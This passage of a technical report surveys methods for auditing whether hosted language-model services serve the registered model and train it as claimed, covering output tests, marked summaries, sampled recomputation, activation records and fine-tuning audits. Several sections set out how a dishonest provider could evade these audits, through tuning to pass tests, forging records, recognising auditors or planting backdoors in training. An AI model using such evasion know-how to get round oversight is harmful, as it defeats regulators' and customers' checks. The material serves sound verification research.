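With a = 2%, q = 42% and f = 14%, the estimated share of substitution is 30%. At that share, IRIS had an average power of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. Those figures cover only pairs of models whose answers differed enough for the method to work. Estimating the share also requires samples from the model that was actually substituted.

### Honest changes that look like substitution

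The same weights can produce quite different answers. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model answers 7 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2, then at T = 0.5 the share of sevens becomes

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94.

A large enough test at a fixed temperature would reject this honest service. But no temperature can bring the share of sevens below half, so a stable 30% needs another explanation. The cause could be a different model or a system prompt (instructions the provider adds to every request) asking for low numbers.

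In the *API-TAIL* experiments, one endpoint added its own system prompt, which was openly documented. The method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. When the researchers left penalties for repeating words out of the honest configurations, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%.

Reduced numerical precision tends to cause the opposite error. Endpoints that rounded each weight to about four bits passed the test on short answers. The method could therefore flag a documented instruction but miss an unannounced reduction in precision.

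More sensitive tests do not solve this. Zhang and colleagues used IRIS to compare providers selling the same model and found differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to rounding and low-level software. A regulator has to decide which of these differences are acceptable before a test can show a violation. Accepting more of them also reduces a test's power to detect violations. An adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues caught none of the 10% substitutions with 200 requests when its thresholds were broad enough to accept the honest configurations in *API-TAIL*.

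Cai and colleagues found software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitution. They tried the main methods against attacks that included rounded weights and random mixtures of models. Statistical tests on the text worked against some attacks but not others. Token probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many services do not return them. If a substitute is close enough to the real model, its outputs look like ordinary variation. Methods from 2026 catch smaller substitutions than earlier ones did, but the older-release result in *API-TAIL* shows that the problem remains.

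A provider may also cheat on the test itself. Repeated requests for random numbers are easy to recognise, although an auditor can reword them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a less conspicuous method, in which the auditor sends ordinary prompts once each and ranks each answer among answers from a local copy of the model. But Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that no set of test prompts can catch a provider that has tuned a changed system to pass them. I/O testing is best at catching mistakes and low-effort fraud.

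### Hidden marks in reasoning summaries

Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* describes SumMark, a way to mark these summaries. For each registered model, the auditor uses a secret key to select about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small set of added weights that makes the model use those words slightly more often, but only in summaries. To check a response, the auditor counts the selected words and compares the total with what is expected from the registered model.

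With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the type of task. The lowest rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. The main experiments used four small models with public weights, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

Translating the summaries into another language and back cut the average detection rate on mathematics to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate marked summaries fooled the auditor 62.9% of the time.

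Unlike the other methods, this one requires the provider's cooperation. The auditor must have access to the real model during setup, and the provider must run the added weights. The method also certifies only the summary, so a provider could have the registered model write the summary and a cheaper model write the answer.

### Proprietary models have no public reference

Nobody outside the provider can run a proprietary model as a reference, whereas anyone can download Llama and do so. An auditor's alternatives depend on who is under suspicion.

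A tester can check a reseller by comparing its answers with those of the provider's official service. *KBF* (2026) does this with factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which the official service answers consistently and a cheaper model often answers differently. The method caught all 155 substitutions in a test across 16 endpoints and rejected none of the 16 genuine controls. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of endpoints failed an identity check.

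None of this helps when the auditor suspects the provider itself, because the official service would be both the service being tested and the reference, so the auditor needs a separate copy of the model.

| Method | Requests per audit | What the auditor needs to test a proprietary model's own provider |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | Answers from a copy known to be genuine |
| Bruckner | About 120 to 600 | The same, and a way to turn off hidden reasoning |
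| Zhang and colleagues | Set for each case | Answers from a genuine copy and from likely substitutes |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | The weights, or a provider-run scoring service that the auditor trusts |
| SumMark | One summary | Access during setup, and added weights in the live service |

The European Commission could obtain a reference copy of the model under its access rules, and an Illinois auditor could ask to use one on the developer's premises. The auditor would have to verify that the copy was the registered model, for example by checking its hash, because a provider serving a substitute could supply that substitute as the reference and pass every test. With a genuine copy, the auditor could also get stronger evidence by recomputing individual answers on the provider's premises. Public testing would still help the auditor decide which answers or periods to examine. Brundage and colleagues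 include statistical model signatures in assurance level AAL-2.

### Comparing a service with its own past

An auditor without a reference copy of the model can save a service's answers and compare later answers with them. This shows whether the service has changed, but not whether it was running the right model to begin with.

For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the prompt "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token returned. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but had more difficulty detecting fine-tuning through a small added set of weights. In the live services, they found 37 suspected changes, none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers' models,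 returned these probabilities.

A later method from the same group, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026), needs only the output text. It searches for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied in probability. At the lowest temperature, the model's output on these prompts alternates between the two tokens, and even a tiny change in the weights can make one of them appear every time. On a prompt where one token is clearly the most likely, the model always outputs that token, so a small change in the weights has no visible effect.

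Each check sends five such prompts three times each. An unchanged model has a 1/4 chance of giving the same token all three times on a given prompt, and a (1/4)⁵ chance, or about one in a thousand, of doing so on all five. In laboratory tests, a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One host, Together AI, confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The method failed on two other endpoints because they hid the reasoning before the answer, so it shares the main limitation of single-token fingerprints.

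Such a small check would also miss many partial faults. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, 15 independent requests would have had about an 11% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once, and a single odd answer would not have stood out.

Providers' version labels cannot replace testing. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 values of OpenAI's "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the configuration behind each response. Between March and May 2026, identical requests to six model names returned between 37 and 223 different codes per name. The names included dated snapshots, which customers treat as fixed versions. A code may also reflect hardware or software, so these differences do not show that OpenAI kept changing the weights. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the codes mean, has marked the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

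An auditor can therefore use an alarm to decide when to ask questions, but must get the explanation from the provider. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of the earlier changes they had detected, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The European Commission could ask a provider the same questions under Article 91 of the AI Act.

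## Recomputing a sample of the model's answers

An auditor with a genuine copy of the weights can recompute individual answers from the provider's records. Recomputing every answer would take too much computation, so the auditor checks a random sample. The provider must commit to the records before it learns which ones the auditor will pick.

### Commit, draw, recompute

An audit of this kind could run as follows.

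1. The provider publishes a hash of the weights it claims to serve, together with the software version and numerical precision.
2. For each request, the provider stores the full prompt (including its own hidden instructions), the settings, every token of the answer and the random seed, a number that determines all the random draws. It hashes this record and sends the hash to the customer with the answer, as a receipt.
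3. Every hour, the provider combines the receipts into a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. It publishes the root.
4. The auditor draws request numbers at random.
5. The provider hands over those records, each with the hashes that link it to the root (about 20 for a log of a million requests).
6. The auditor runs the committed weights on each record and compares the results.

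The provider has to commit to the root before the auditor draws the sample. If the provider knew that the auditor wanted requests 17 and 40,202, it could run the real model on those two and falsify the rest of the log. *NanoZK* (2026), a scheme for proving a model's layers one by one, sets the same condition. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) applies the rule within a single answer. The provider commits to every chunk of the computation before anyone draws the chunks it must prove.

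The provider must also be unable to repeat the draw. Some schemes have no live auditor and calculate the draw from the commitment, so a provider could change a trivial detail and try again until the draw missed the bad parts. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts. If half of a computation is wrong, 105 random checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and 2⁶⁴ attempts raise that to at most 2⁻⁴¹. If the provider could not repeat the draw, 41 checks would give the same protection.

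An auditor should count a refusal to hand over a record as a failed check. Otherwise the provider could withhold the records that would expose it and claim they were lost. The provider could also leave requests out of the log, but a customer whose receipt is missing from the tree can show that the log is incomplete.

### How many answers to check

Suppose the wrong model answers a fraction f of requests. One random check lands on a correctly served request with probability 1 − f, so n independent checks all do so with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one bad answer, the auditor needs

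(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f).

At f = 1%, this is 2.996 / 0.01005 ≈ 298.1, which rounds up to 299 checks. At f = 0.1%, it is 2,995. The result is approximately 3/f. It doesn't depend on the total number of requests, so at f = 1%, 299 checks are enough whether a service handles a million requests a day or a billion.

Anthropic's routing fault initially occurred at a rate of about 0.8%, so 373 reliable checks would probably have revealed it. The hidden restriction on Fable 5 affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic, so detecting it would have taken about 10,000 checks.

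Passing the audit shows only that f is probably small. A provider that substitutes another model on 0.5% of requests would still pass 299 checks about 22% of the time.

### What breaks the formula

The formula assumes that a check always recognises a bad answer. If it does so only with probability d, the chance of detecting nothing becomes (1 − f·d)ⁿ. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an auditing scheme for hosted models, measured d under several kinds of cheating. The lowest value was 42% when a smaller model replaced the claimed one, and 1.3% when the provider rounded numbers to 8 bits instead of 16. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detection at those rates.

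| Share of bad answers | Reliable checks | Checks that catch 42% | Checks that catch 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 70 | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 299 | 712 | about 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 7,100 | about 230,000 |

False alarms further increase the number of checks needed. If one honest answer in 100,000 fails, an auditor who makes 3,000 checks a day and acts on every failure would wrongly accuse an honest provider about once a month. Guo and colleagues therefore allow three failures a day, which makes bad answers harder to detect in a single day. Suppose 10% of answers are bad and each check catches 1% of them. The chance of at least one failure among 3,000 checks is 95%, but the chance of more than three is only about 35%. Repeating the checks daily makes up for this, since the same provider would have about a two-in-a-million chance of escaping detection for 30 days in a row.

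Cheating is harder to detect when it is spread unevenly across a service. When Anthropic's fault was at its worst, 18 checks would have been enough to find it on the company's own service, but finding it on Amazon's cloud would have taken about 1,660. An auditor should therefore draw a separate sample for each cloud, region and product, and perhaps for each large customer. Otherwise a provider could send all of one hospital's requests to a cheaper model while f stayed close to zero for the service as a whole.

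Finally, every check will pass if the provider committed to the cheaper model, so someone still has to confirm that the committed file is the model that went through safety testing.

### Why two honest runs differ

Rounding complicates the last step, comparing the results. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A large model does billions of additions for each token, in an order that depends on the chip.

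That order depends partly on how busy the server is. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and a different batch size can change the order. Thinking Machines Lab, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, called this the primary reason nearly all hosted models give varying results. The type of chip, the number of chips sharing the model and the software version also affect the results. Mixture-of-experts models have another source of variation, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). They send each token through only a few parts of the network, and other customers' requests in the batch can influence which parts process it.

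Most of these differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything after it may change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most probable token, and produced 80 different answers.

An auditor can avoid most of this divergence by feeding the model the recorded answer instead of having it generate a new one. At each position, the auditor calculates what the model would have produced given the recorded tokens before that position, so a different choice at one position doesn't affect the next. This is also faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times.

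### What identical answers would cost

A provider could instead make its service deterministic, so that the same input always gives exactly the same numbers. The auditor would then need no tolerance for numerical differences.

The first widely used approach was to write low-level routines whose results do not depend on batch size. Thinking Machines Lab reported a 61.5% slowdown for its version. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to 34.35% in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). This approach can also slow down requests from customers who do not need determinism. In the *LLM-42* (2026) experiments, one deterministic request in a batch of 11 cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%.

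Later systems add less overhead. *CoRun* (2026) controls the size and shape of each computation while keeping the ordinary fast routines, and this gave 15% to 324% more throughput than the batch-independent approach. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% extra delay, though this was on one generation of Nvidia chips with a fixed set of software.

The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two common serving programs, do not fully work. *Vosti* (2026) tested them by varying batch sizes, how the server splits long prompts, the reuse of earlier computation and whether the model was reading or writing, and both modes produced mismatches. A difference between reading and writing would be a particular problem for an auditor who checks answers by having the model read them. Mixed hardware is also a problem, because determinism on one type of chip does not make another type give the same numbers.

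The trend is encouraging, however. According to *Vosti*, DeepSeek-V4's developers built batch-independent routines into their training system. A regulator should probably still plan for a tolerance for most large services.

### Compact records of single answers

A record that contains only text gives the auditor little to compare. A better record includes some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. Saving all of them would take far too much space, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves only the 128 largest from the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens. It keeps the largest because rounding mostly disturbs small activations. Each save takes 258 bytes, so a 1,000-token answer needs about 8 kilobytes.

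The checker recalculates the activations and counts how many of the 128 differ in rough size. The method rejects a run if more than 38 differ. In unaltered runs on different chips and software, at most 28 differed. At least 67 differed when the researchers secretly changed the system prompt, and at least 125 when they used another model. The method made no errors in these tests, which used models of between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

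TOPLOC has also been used in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained on computers that its developers did not control, where checkers verified the work up to 100 times faster than the machines produced it. The checkers could check batches at random, and a machine that submitted a bad batch was penalized.

Such a record shows that the activations match the text, but not that the model wrote the text. A provider could have a small model write the answer, then have the large model read it once and save the activations. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect this. Karvonen and colleagues reply that the provider would save little, because it must run the large model anyway. Their reply seems too optimistic given their own estimate of how much cheaper it is for a model to read text than to write it.

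Their method, Token-DiFR, covers this gap by checking the choice of each token. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. Suppose the model scores "pain" at 2.0 and "ache" at 1.5, and the seed produces noise of 0.1 and 0.7. The totals are 2.1 and 2.2, so the next word should be "ache". If the record has "pain" instead, the difference is 0.1, which rounding might explain. A recorded word with a total of −3.0 would leave a difference of 5.2, too large for rounding to be a credible explanation.

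In honest runs with the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Averaging the gaps over 300 tokens separated honest answers almost perfectly from those of a model with weights rounded to 4 bits. A subtler shortcut, rounding only the model's stored results for earlier tokens to 8 bits, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The provider needs to save only the text, settings and seed, but the checker needs the weights. For a proprietary model, the checker must therefore be an auditor with inside access. Customers of models with public weights can already run a simpler check with the randomness turned off, although a provider could cheat by serving the real model only when the randomness is off.

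Karvonen and colleagues also tested Activation-DiFR, a compressed record of activations, which detected 4-bit rounding from two tokens. They recommend using it with the token check when the stakes are high. *TensorCommitments* (2026) lets the checker test selected activations against a commitment without rerunning the model.

### What a tolerance lets through

A tolerance has to be at least as wide as the largest difference between honest runs, and a cheat that changes the numbers by less than that will pass. The width therefore depends on which runs the auditor counts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of Nvidia chip for a 30-billion-parameter model, their standard score could no longer reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, though it could when the checker used the same type of chip as the provider. One ordinary software package gave differences about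 as large as those from the 8-bit saving, so the researchers left it out of their main honest set. A regulator would also have to decide which chips and software to accept, and providers would have reasons to argue for accepting more of them.

If providers had to log the chip type and software version for each request, the auditor could recompute answers on a matching machine and use a narrower tolerance. *TAO* (2025) instead narrows the tolerance by setting a separate limit for each type of operation, based on the rules of computer arithmetic and on measured errors. It also traces a dispute to the single operation that caused it.

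Neither approach removes the problem. Jin and colleagues found that deliberate changes can be small enough to pass as rounding error in a common 16-bit format, and they recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic for checking answers. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect. This last limit is the most worrying for a safety regulator, because numerical distance, like computing power, is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is.

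### IMMACULATE

The scheme by Guo and colleagues is for auditors who are not allowed to see the weights. The provider first publishes a hash of a full-precision version of its model. While answering a request, the provider saves the scores behind every choice, including the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and it returns a hash of those scores with the answer. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, waits for the answer, then immediately identifies itself and demands a proof.

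The provider recomputes the sampled answers itself. The prototype does this in 32-bit arithmetic inside a secure enclave, making the full-precision model follow the recorded choices and measuring how far apart the two sets of probabilities are at each step. The auditor sees only the distribution of those distances. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the enclave, but it would require much more computation.

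The scheme relies on rare large distances to detect changes to the model. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps in honest runs, 1.7% with 8-bit rounding and 11% when the 8-billion-parameter version was used instead. The scheme flags an answer if the distance exceeds a set limit at too many steps. It caught 42% of the smaller model's answers to school mathematics problems and at least 95% of its answers to factual questions. It caught only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers produced with 8-bit rounding, so it relies on thousands of audits.

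Saving the scores reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1%. Proving an answer took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it, so an answer that took ten seconds to generate would take about 67 minutes to two and a half hours to prove. This is practical for a few thousand audits a day on a service that handles a billion requests.

Storage may be the larger burden. At roughly 1 kilobyte per token, a service that writes 500 billion tokens a day would save 500 terabytes of data daily, compared with about 4 terabytes for TOPLOC. Guo and colleagues let the provider delete the data after a deadline if nobody asks for an audit. A short deadline saves money but prevents later investigations of older answers, so it is less useful to a regulator than to a customer who complains at once.

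The researchers tested thousands of answers and saw no false alarms. They estimated the false-alarm rate of less than one in 100,000 from a statistical model of extreme values. Because they did not observe this rate directly, one failed check would be a weak basis for a fine.

The scheme assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests and only to save money or overcharge. It also assumes that the provider cannot recognise the auditor. That could be hard to ensure, because each demand for a proof reveals that the account belongs to the auditor. The auditor would need a steady supply of new accounts, or would have to hold its demands until the end of a period and require the provider to keep the data until then.

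### Checking one path through the model

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) proposes checking randomly chosen steps of the computation behind an answer, without rerunning the answer in full. The provider publishes a Merkle root for its weights in advance and sends a second root, covering all the activations, with each answer. The checker picks one number in the output at random, and the provider reveals that number along with the weights and earlier activations that should have produced it. The checker recalculates the number, picks one of those earlier activations at random and repeats the process, layer by layer, back to the prompt.

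Checking a complete path works better than checking scattered points because related models compute much the same thing in their early layers and differ mainly in later ones. One end of the path is the prompt, which the provider cannot alter.

On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds. In the same comparison, zkLLM, a system that proves the whole computation in zero knowledge, took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. The evidence from the activation method was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

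The method distinguished the model's chat version from its base version on every path tested, although the test used only 25 short texts. The researchers also tried to forge activations that would fit the real weights while supporting a different output. They evaluated about 3.5 million paths in one such attack on the language model, and none came close to passing.

Those results support only the claim that the method catches a provider who runs a noticeably different model. Anchuri and colleagues leave open whether it can stop one who forges the record more cleverly. If a provider altered a single number in a layer of 4,096, one random path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it. By the sample-size formula, a 95% chance of detection would take about 12,300 paths. Anchuri and colleagues also note that rounding in low-precision models may give a provider more room to cheat undetected.

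For proprietary models, confidentiality is a more immediate obstacle. The checker must know the model's architecture, and every path reveals some weights and activations, so a long series of audits would gradually disclose the model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest wrapping each path in a zero-knowledge proof, which should take far less computing power than proving the whole computation, but they have not built this.

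Song's *FlashProve-Next* does hide the weights while checking random parts of an answer. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Song chose that limit because the most common cheat, sending a request to a cheaper model, makes the whole computation wrong. Lowering the limit to 10% would raise the number of samples per answer from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6.

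## Auditing a fine-tuning run from its recorded steps

Recomputing answers can show which model a provider used, but not how the provider made it. To check a claim about how the model was made, an auditor can apply the same method to a training run. The provider commits to a record of the run's steps, and the auditor recomputes a random sample of them. Training is harder to sample because an auditor can recompute one customer's answer without looking at any other, but step 500 of a training run starts from the weights that step 499 produced.

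In March 2026, Jin and colleagues published AFTUNE, a system for auditing the fine-tuning of proprietary models from recorded steps. It lets a customer check a fine-tuning job without seeing the weights, then check the tuned model's answers in much the same way.

### A grid of layers and steps

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which transforms the activations it receives and passes the result to the next. In a training step, activations flow forward through the layers to produce a prediction. Gradients, which measure how a small change in each activation or weight would affect the prediction error, then flow backward through the layers. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights. Many optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, and this internal state affects later steps.

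AFTUNE divides this work into a grid, with layers along one side and steps along the other. If a provider trains Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights and 40 layers, on 2,048 examples in batches of 16, the run takes 128 steps. With blocks of four layers by eight steps, the grid has 10 × 16 = 160 blocks.

The provider divides the run into blocks, each covering a group of layers over a group of steps, and records only what passes between blocks. This includes the activations and gradients that pass between groups of layers at every step, and the weights and optimizer state that pass from one group of steps to the next. A checker can recalculate everything inside a block from these records. Neighbouring blocks share the records between them, so the provider stores each record once.

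The provider also hashes each record and sends the customer the hash. Hashing a large record sequentially would delay training, so AFTUNE splits it into chunks of a few thousand numbers, hashes the chunks in parallel on the GPU, and then hashes the list of chunk hashes into one short string. Hashing still typically accounts for most of the extra training time.

### Replaying one block

When training is over, the customer picks a block and the check runs on the provider's premises.

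1. The customer uses attestation to confirm that a secure enclave is running the agreed checking program.
2. The enclave loads the weights and optimizer state for the block's layers and compares them with the hashes.
3. For each step in the block, it loads the incoming activations and gradients, checks their hashes, and repeats the forward pass, the backward pass and the update.
4. It compares its results with the recorded ones, within a numerical tolerance, and sends the customer only the verdict.

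The weights never leave the provider. The enclave in the experiments had 16 GB of memory, too little to train a large language model but enough for one block. It ran on a CPU, so checking did not take GPUs away from other work.

To save space, the provider can store the full weights at only some step boundaries, by default every eighth. To audit a block that starts between saved states, it must first retrain from the previous one, and the result must match the committed hash. This requires deterministic training on the same hardware and software. A provider that has since replaced its chips might be unable to rebuild an old run, which matters more to a regulator than to a customer who checks immediately.

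### Why local checks add up

Suppose a run starts from 5 and adds the customer's numbers, 3, 1 and 4, one at a time. The correct record is 5, 8, 9, 13. A provider that wants to deliver 20 must record at least one false sum, such as 9 + 4 = 20, and anyone who checks that sum will notice. The provider cannot change the starting number or the customer's numbers, because the customer already knows them.

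In AFTUNE, the known starting points are the customer's examples and the hash of the base model, which the provider must publish before the two sides sign a fine-tuning contract. Every other input to a block is the output of a neighbouring block: activations from the layers before it, gradients from the layers after it, and weights from the steps before it. If every block passes, the delivered weights match the result of the agreed run to within the tolerance.

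Xia, Xu and Wang warn in *ReplayAudit* (2026) that, over a long run, a dishonest provider could build up a hidden change from pieces that are each within the audit's tolerance. Jin and colleagues found that a successful attack on the weights needed changes orders of magnitude larger than rounding error, but they tested changes made all at once, not spread over many blocks.

Checking only a sample also weakens the guarantee. If the sample misses a corrupted block of training steps, every other block can still pass, because each later check starts from the corrupted result. That one block could leave a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) in the finished model.

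### What the records cost

The costs depend on the size of the blocks. Jin and colleagues measured them for Qwen3-14B:

| Block size | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 examples | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers × 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| 4 layers × 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| 4 layers × 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

Rebuilding a block's starting weights can add as much as 40 seconds to a check. Checking all 160 blocks of the middle configuration in a single enclave would take about three and a half hours, even though the run itself took just over two minutes. Several enclaves can share the work, but for a long run the customer will probably have to check only a sample of the blocks.

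Storage grows with the number of examples. If the hospital in the earlier example fine-tuned this model on 3,000 summaries, going through them three times, the records would take up about 900 GB. A provider's own run on a million examples would need about 100 terabytes. Storage and training time could well be higher in practice, because the measurements used a very simple optimizer. With AdamW, a popular optimizer that keeps running averages, the extra training time for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 21% to 33%, and storage from 146 to 207 GB. Training only a small added set of weights still took about 151 GB for Qwen3-14B, because the activations and gradients have to be stored either way.

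Running the whole job inside an enclave would make the records unnecessary. When Jin and colleagues tried this with a small image model, training took 211 seconds instead of 7, an overhead of about 3,000%, compared with 26% to 71% for AFTUNE. The large language models did not fit in the enclave. These tests used enclaves on ordinary processors, and newer enclaves that include the graphics chip may do much better.

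### Cheats that touch few blocks

The sampling odds work as they do for answers, except that the number of blocks is limited and the auditor never draws the same one twice. Suppose a run has 1,000 blocks, 100 are corrupt and the customer checks ten (1%). The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 65%.

If only one block is corrupt, the chance is 10/1000, or 1%, and the customer would have to check 950 blocks to raise it to 95%. What matters most is therefore how few blocks a provider needs to corrupt. Jin and colleagues worked this out for several kinds of cheating on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with blocks of four layers by eight steps:

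| Cheat | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skipping a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisoning 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisoning 10% of the examples | 10%, all at the input | 97.8% |
| Replacing every layer at one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
| Altering 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

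A provider that skips steps to save money is easy to catch, because each missing step affects every layer. Poisoned examples have to enter through the first group of layers, so a customer worried about them can check only the blocks for those layers, the input blocks. In the table, a customer who can check 10% of all blocks can cover most of the input blocks. One published backdoor attack used 1,401 poisoned examples, which would touch at least 22 input blocks of four steps each. Checking a tenth of the input blocks would catch it about 90% of the time.

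Direct changes to the weights are the hardest to find because they may affect only one block, anywhere in the grid. Halving the number of layers in each block makes the same change cover two blocks and raises the last figure in the table from 50% to 75%, but it requires more recording. To raise the figure further, the customer can only check more blocks, or all of them.

Jin and colleagues prefer audits that start after training ends, because enclave activity during the run could reveal which blocks the customer tends to choose. They also argue that even a low chance of detection deters cheating, since being caught once would destroy the customer's trust. This argument is persuasive when the cheater is a company trying to save money, but less so when it is an employee or intruder planting a backdoor, who would not bear most of that loss.

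### Checking answers, and the problem with bfloat16

For inference, AFTUNE treats each request as a single step with only a forward pass. The provider records the activations between groups of layers, and the enclave replays the group the customer picks. With Qwen3-14B, this added 7% to 15% to the response time and took about 1 to 3 MB of storage per request. A check took 18 to 27 seconds.

The tolerance is a bigger problem here than in training. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest changes to the recorded activations that would alter a model's output. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format widely used for large models, many of those changes were no larger than the normal rounding differences between the provider's chips and the enclave. Any threshold strict enough to catch them would also reject many honestly computed answers. In the 32-bit format float32, the rounding differences were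 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and even the smallest successful attack was clearly distinguishable from them.

Because of those results, they advise using at least 32-bit arithmetic. They add that a provider would rarely have time to calculate such an attack before the customer expects a reply, but they do not treat this as a guarantee. Float32 numbers use twice as much memory as bfloat16 numbers, so a rule that relied on AFTUNE to check live answers could force a provider to change how it serves its model. The figures above probably do not include the cost of that change.

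### Earlier attempts

The idea of checking a sample of training steps goes back at least to *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), which proposed hashing saved versions of a model and repeating some of the training between them. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a similar scheme for developers who needed to prove that they had trained a model, for instance in an ownership dispute. The developer saved the weights at intervals and listed the examples used in between. A verifier retrained from one saved point to the next and accepted the log if the resulting weights were close enough to the saved ones. To save effort, the verifier could check the largest changes first, since these seemed the most likely to be fake. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as honest training.

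That turned out to be wrong. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included all the original authors, produced forgeries that passed verification and took a fraction of the computation earlier ones needed. The forgeries passed partly because nobody knew how to set the tolerance well, since no theory predicts how rounding noise affects training. The rule for choosing which steps to check was also predictable, so a forger could steer the verifier towards steps that would pass. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably robust version would need a better theory of how training works.

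Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, addressed the harder problem of showing a regulator or customer which data produced a model, even if the developer is willing to spend heavily on a forgery. They called this proof-of-training-data. They proposed deriving the run's random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing a single character in the data changes both. This makes it very hard to design examples that lead to a chosen result.

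They also found that a model does unusually well, for a while, on examples it has just seen. For an example d, they measured

memorisation = average error on unseen examples − error on d.

If this figure does not rise sharply at the point where the developer says it used d, the log is suspect. These tests needed only 1% of the data and took about 1.3% as much compute as the training run, though the main experiments used a model with only 124 million parameters.

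Choi and colleagues acknowledged that their tests would miss a modest amount of undeclared data added in a few places, which could be enough for a backdoor. In *OVIG* (2026), Su, Yao and colleagues designed an attack that got past both proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data in at least one setting each.

Newer schemes still rerun parts of the training, but they keep the random choice of segments secret until the provider has committed to its records. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) found that their statistical tests could not distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that reused genuine training statistics, while rerunning random segments exposed the fabrications. Their models had at most 500,000 parameters, but a plausible log is easy to make for a model of any size. A regulator should not accept a provider's charts of falling error as proof of how it trained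 a model.

### Replay with a smaller tolerance, or none

Xia and colleagues avoid the need for a tolerance by making training fully deterministic. The auditor replays a step on the same type of chip with the same software, and the result must match the original bit for bit. In their tests on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way took 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the examples. Nearly all of the extra time came from the deterministic routines rather than from keeping records.

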